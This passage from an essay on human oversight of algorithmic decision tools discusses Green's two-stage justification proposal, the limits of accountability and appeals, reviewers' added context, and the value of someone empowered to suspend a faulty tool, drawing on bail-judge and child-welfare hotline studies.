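In the first stage, a government agency has to justify the tool in writing. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For other uses, the right division of work between people and the tool depends on how far rigorous testing has shown that the tool can be trusted and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances.

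| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the two mixed cases, at the top left and bottom right, people decide by default. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would first test how members of the public use the tool, which is cheap and can reveal obvious problems, and then test the professionals who would use it at work. After adoption, it would keep monitoring the professionals' overrides, for example to see whether they treated racial groups differently.

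In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public has to review and approve it before the tool goes into use.

The first stage goes further than the AI Act, which doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A hospital following the first stage would run an experiment like the drafted-message one on its own doctors before buying the software.

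The proposal has drawbacks. A small agency may not be able to afford the experiments. Waiting for evidence also leaves decisions to people, who may decide badly. If the results from the mid-Atlantic city are right, most of its judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm. The second stage was designed for public bodies, and private hospitals and employers have no obvious equivalent to democratic approval.

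### Does accountability reduce errors?

Supporters of human oversight can answer that it has purposes besides correcting errors. In *Better together?*, a legal article on the AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify two in the literature: making someone accountable for the outcome, and bringing empathy and context into decisions. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims, one reason being that it does not address the duration of oversight.

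The argument from accountability starts from the fact that an AI system can't be sued or punished, and can't compensate anyone. If a doctor confirms a diagnosis, the patient has someone who must explain it. People can value this accountability even if the doctor's review doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

Accountability might reduce errors if reviewers take more care when they expect to answer for their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested a version of this idea on judges facing competitive elections. Shortly before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and after the election the judges returned to their earlier behavior. Public pressure changed the judges' decisions without making their use of the algorithm more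 effective. Other forms of accountability, such as having to give written reasons to a colleague, might work better, but that would need separate evidence.

Accountability is a separate good from accuracy unless someone shows otherwise, and a legislature can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to get it. The legislature should find out how large the loss is, because the people who bear it may not be the ones who value the accountability. It could also look for ways to get the same benefit with less loss of accuracy. For example, a named official could answer for a tool's results and explain individual decisions without overriding them case by case.

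Appeals are different because they can correct errors directly. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly rejects 50 claims, ten of those claimants appeal, and a reviewer reverses eight of the decisions. The reviewer got 80% of her cases right, but the appeals corrected only 16% of the wrong rejections. Green objects to relying on appeals because many people lack the knowledge or means to bring one, and those who do may suffer harm while they wait. An assessor can count appeals as a mitigation only for the share of errors they correct in time.

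### Facts and values that the tool leaves out

The argument from context combines two claims. The first is a claim about errors: reviewers know relevant facts the system lacks. There is good evidence for this in some settings, including the Allegheny hotline. It supports a lower risk score if the assessor can name the information, show that reviewers have it when they decide, and check that they use it well. The last condition matters because the weaker judges also had extra information, and it made their decisions worse.

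The other claim is that people can apply values that a system's designers left out. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or has to care for siblings. The teacher might decide that applying the marking scheme rigidly would be unfair, and extend a deadline or offer a different kind of assessment. This wouldn't be correcting an error in the usual sense, because the automated grade could be accurate by the marking scheme.

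Whether such a change reduces error depends on the purpose of the decision. The law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released someone out of sympathy was departing from her task. The hotline workers had a wider job, and the risk score was one of several things they had to consider. An organisation that wants reviewers to apply wider values should write down which ones. Otherwise it can't tell humane exceptions from prejudiced ones or count how often each occurs.

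Even then, the reviewer may give those values less weight than her employer expects. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public paid more attention to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

### Keeping someone able to stop the system

A person with the authority to switch a system off can limit the damage from a fault that affects many cases. If a fault causes 20 wrong decisions a day, someone who stops the system after two days instead of 30 prevents 560 of them, even if she never corrects an individual decision. How much this reduces risk depends on how soon she notices the fault and whether she can act on it. Sterz and colleagues point out that she has no real influence in an organisation that ignores her actions by default.

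Reviewing individual cases may not be a good way to find such faults, because one odd score gives a worker little reason to suspect the software. The Allegheny workers overrode many of the wrong scores but don't seem to have realised that the tool itself was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. Someone who compared a few hundred scores with the original records would probably find the problem quickly. That person would need the authority to suspend the tool but wouldn't need to approve each decision.
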